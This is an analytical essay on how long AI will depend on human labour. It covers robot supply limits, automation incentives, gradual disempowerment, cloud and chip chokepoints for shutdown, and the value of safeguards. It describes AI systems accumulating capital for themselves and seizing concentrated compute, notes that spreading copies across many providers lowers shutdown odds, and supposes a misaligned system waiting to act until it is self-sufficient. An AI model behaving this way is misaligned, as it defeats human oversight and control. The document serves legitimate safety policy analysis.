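Humanoid robot production has continued to grow quickly, but estimates of its size vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two estimates of worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026, 19,100 and more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. The figures may differ partly because some manufacturers count wheeled robots with a human-like upper body as humanoids.

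Most of these humanoid robots are not replacing workers. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that 33.6% went to entertainment and 27% to research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 12.8% and logistics 4.9%, which together would be about 3,900 robots. By comparison, factories installed more than 600,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025 and had 5 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026).

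Forecasts for humanoid robots vary widely. The market research company IDC (2026) expects shipments to pass 510,000 by 2030, while Fortune (2026) cites a forecast that shipments of advanced robots could exceed a million a year by the early 2030s. Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, annual production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million.

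The most important limit on humanoid robot production is the supply of reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them were used for that purpose. More complex hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. Factory construction also limits production, because a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West.

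These forecasts allow a rough check on Lee's objection about scale. If manufacturers built 10 million humanoids in 2031 and doubled production every year, the total built would pass 100 million in 2034. If they built 510,000 in 2030, it would pass 100 million in 2037 at the same growth rate, or in 2042 if production doubled every two years. These dates assume that no robots wear out. Production could therefore grow fast enough to meet Cotra's date, but that would probably require a sudden improvement in what robots can do within the next few years.

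Robots that build robots could accelerate this growth. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to begin by directing human workers. They estimate that this could raise total output about tenfold by doubling each worker's output, then tripling it through better management, and doubling the number of manual workers. In the next stage, automated factories could copy themselves about once a year, whereas the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

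Binder reaches a similar growth rate by a different method, using US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another. An economy in which machines did all the work could reinvest most of its output in more machines and double about once a year. If it reinvested only half, it would double every 20 months. These figures assume AI can already do any cognitive work a person can, and Binder does not claim to know when that will happen.

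A few remaining human jobs would not slow this growth much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other tasks could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But if that task was essential, AI systems would still depend on those workers, so people could still have the power to stop an economy that looked almost fully automated.

### Why competing firms would end the dependence

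Cotra expects AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, because they could then expand faster and more cheaply. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay this by more than a couple of years. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. If a supplier was slow to automate, an AI company could try to make the product itself.

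Lee is less sure that automating chip factories would be worthwhile. He thinks their routine work is probably already automated and most of the remaining staff repair machines. Replacing them would save their wages but might not produce many more chips. Automation would be more valuable if a shortage of experts was keeping companies from building new factories, and the difficulty of moving chip production to the United States suggests that it is.

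Competition can lead firms to automate more than they would if they decided together. According to *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces a worker keeps the saving but shares the loss of that worker's spending with other firms. Suppose replacing a worker saves 10 and the lost spending costs the industry 15. If the industry has five equal firms, each loses 3, so the firm that replaces the worker gains 7 while the industry loses 5. Negotiations between each firm and its own workers do not solve this, because most of the cost falls on other firms. The effect is probably weak in chipmaking, since the industry's workers buy very few of its products.

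The loss of human control is a similar externality. If keeping people in essential jobs reduces the danger from AI, everybody benefits, but the company that employs them pays the wages. A monopolist would also ignore most of that benefit and want to save the wages, so having fewer firms would not necessarily slow automation.

Where a firm sits in the supply chain may matter more. AI systems remain dependent on people as long as any essential step needs them. Suppose each supplier of an essential part has a 70% chance of keeping people in charge of production. The dependence then has a 70% chance of lasting if there is one supplier, but only a 17% chance if there are five independent suppliers, because AI systems would need just one fully automated source. A government that wanted to preserve human control could therefore concentrate on the steps with few suppliers.

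Other countries could still develop their own supply chains. Binder argues that if the United States rejected automation and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. If production doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. This pressure to automate would remain even if each country had only one AI developer.

### Whether institutions would still serve people

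*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. People influence governments and companies directly, by voting and choosing what to buy. But companies also serve people because they need workers and customers, and governments because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and pay for labour about 60%.

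If AI does this work better and more cheaply, that second source of influence weakens. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. An automated state could be even less responsive to its citizens, because its security forces might not need people either.

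The obvious remedies could also make people more dependent. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, people would not be poor, but they would rely on a government that no longer relied on them. *Position* (2026), a paper that supports taxing AI, therefore recommends that governments pass the tax before they lose their reason to help citizens.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this argument but disputes that everybody would lose power. People who own shares, land and data centres would still receive income after wages disappeared, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. A few owners and officials might become extremely powerful, but they would have strong reasons to keep control of their AI, and a truthful AI could warn them if they were in danger of losing it. The essay's rough guess is that everybody losing power despite well-aligned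 AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Whether AI systems could own property therefore matters. Suppose AI systems run companies for their own benefit, and these companies hold 1% of all capital, reinvest all their returns and double in size each year. People hold the other 99%, spend half their returns and double their capital every 20 months, as in Binder's example. The AI companies would own 14% of all capital after ten years and 72% after 20. If AI systems owned nothing at the start and nobody gave them anything, their share would stay at zero.

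The essay argues that competition creates no pressure to let AI systems own capital, since an owner can let an AI invest money without transferring ownership. But some legal scholars already want to give AI agents a corporate form. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes such entities and acknowledges that successful ones would accumulate resources, but argues that governments could redistribute the money and that people could still vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would be enough if officials relied on AI to write, interpret and enforce the laws.

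The number of developers affects which outcome is more likely. The critical essay's attempt at a plausible case in which everybody loses power involves about 20 frontier companies, several rival groups of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt models for customers. With so many competitors, no small group could agree to stop. The leaders of only a few developers could more easily agree to keep control of AI, but they might also exclude everyone else from power.

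### A few places to switch AI off

Because the chip and cloud computing markets are concentrated, governments could act through a few companies to stop an AI system. Cutting off TSMC's chips would prevent the system from expanding, but the chips it already had could last for years. A cloud provider could stop the system immediately if it was running in that provider's data centres.

The three largest cloud companies have 61% of the market. If copies of a system were running at all three, and each company had an independent 95% chance of shutting down its copies in time, the chance of stopping every copy would be 86%. With copies at 20 smaller providers, it would be 36%.

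But the same concentration would make computing power easier to seize. An AI system or a group of plotters that gained control of the three largest companies would have 61% of the market's capacity. It would have to take over 31 providers with 2% each to get as much. The three companies also invest in AI developers or build frontier models themselves, so they would lose money by shutting those models down. A developer that owned its data centres would have to shut down its own models.

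The plan described earlier for an international AI project avoids part of this problem, because each founding country could stop the model but none could run it alone. Governments could try similar rules for private data centres, but these would work only if people could cut the power without help from the AI that runs the building.

### How dependence changes the value of safeguards

AI's dependence on people can make safeguards seem unnecessary. In the first section's example, a safeguard costs 5 and cuts the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 2%, while a failure does 200 of harm. Suppose people can limit the harm to 50 by cutting off the system's power. The safeguard then saves society 8% of 50, or 4, which is less than it costs, so even a government that counted everybody's losses would leave it out. If AI later becomes self-sufficient, the harm returns to 200, and society will lack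 a safeguard that would now be worth 16.

Adding the safeguard later might cost more, because people would have to interrupt systems that ran hospitals and power grids. If the cost had risen to 20, the safeguard would no longer be worth adding, even though it would have been well worth the original cost.

If a developer is unsure when the dependence will end and puts the chance that it already has at p, the safeguard is worth 4 + 12p. This exceeds the cost of 5 once p is above one in twelve, or about 8%. On Cotra's forecast, p would be more than 50% in ten years' time, which makes the safeguard worth over 10. Lee puts it below 10% in 20 years' time, which is close to the threshold. With these numbers, even a fairly sceptical government might want the safeguard well before it expected self-sufficient AI.

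A private developer has less reason to plan ahead. If it bears only a fifth of the harm, the safeguard saves it 0.8 now and 3.2 later, so the developer would not build it in either case. Competition could make this worse, because a company that expects a rival to replace its model within months has little reason to prepare for dangers ten years away.

Some safeguards are more valuable while AI systems still need people. Suppose that monitoring lets people cut the power in time, which reduces the harm from a failure from 200 to 50. If the chance of failure is 10%, monitoring reduces the expected harm by 15. Once AI systems are self-sufficient, an alarm may achieve very little, because people may no longer be able to stop them. Developers therefore have good reason to invest in monitoring and shutdown now, but they will later need systems that are safe without either.

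A misaligned system might also wait to act until it no longer needs people. Suppose waiting reduces the present chance of failure to 3%, and the safeguard would cut it to 0.6%. With harm limited to 50, the safeguard is worth only 1.2. The developer would see a good safety record and little reason to improve it, even though the danger had only been postponed.

### Failures that people can and cannot reverse

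The models described earlier make different assumptions about what happens after a failure. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a developer can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more damage, while in Gan's model a catastrophe is final. Withdrawal is a more realistic assumption while AI systems physically depend on people, but finality would become more realistic if they were self-sufficient.

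Whether people can withdraw an unsafe system strongly affects when a developer should release it. In Choi and colleagues' first example, a safe system brings a gain of 30 and an unsafe one does harm of 100, so release is worthwhile for society only if the system is at least 77% likely to be safe. If people could withdraw an unsafe system early enough to limit the harm to 20, a 40% chance of safety would be enough. If the failure were permanent and the harm were 1,000, the system would have to be 97% likely to be safe.

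*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that in a gradual loss of control, handing decisions to AI is an existential danger only if people permanently lose the means to take them back. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes a fairly hopeful view of this, because a slow process gives people time to understand what is happening and respond. But each step could be reversible on its own while making the next harder to reverse, for instance if young people stopped learning a job that AI had taken over.

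People may not know when failures become final. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and nobody is sure whether the few remaining workers are essential. Removing those workers to find out would be unsafe. In the release example, even a 10% chance that a failure would be final, with a loss of 1,000 instead of 20, raises the required chance of safety from 40% to 80%.
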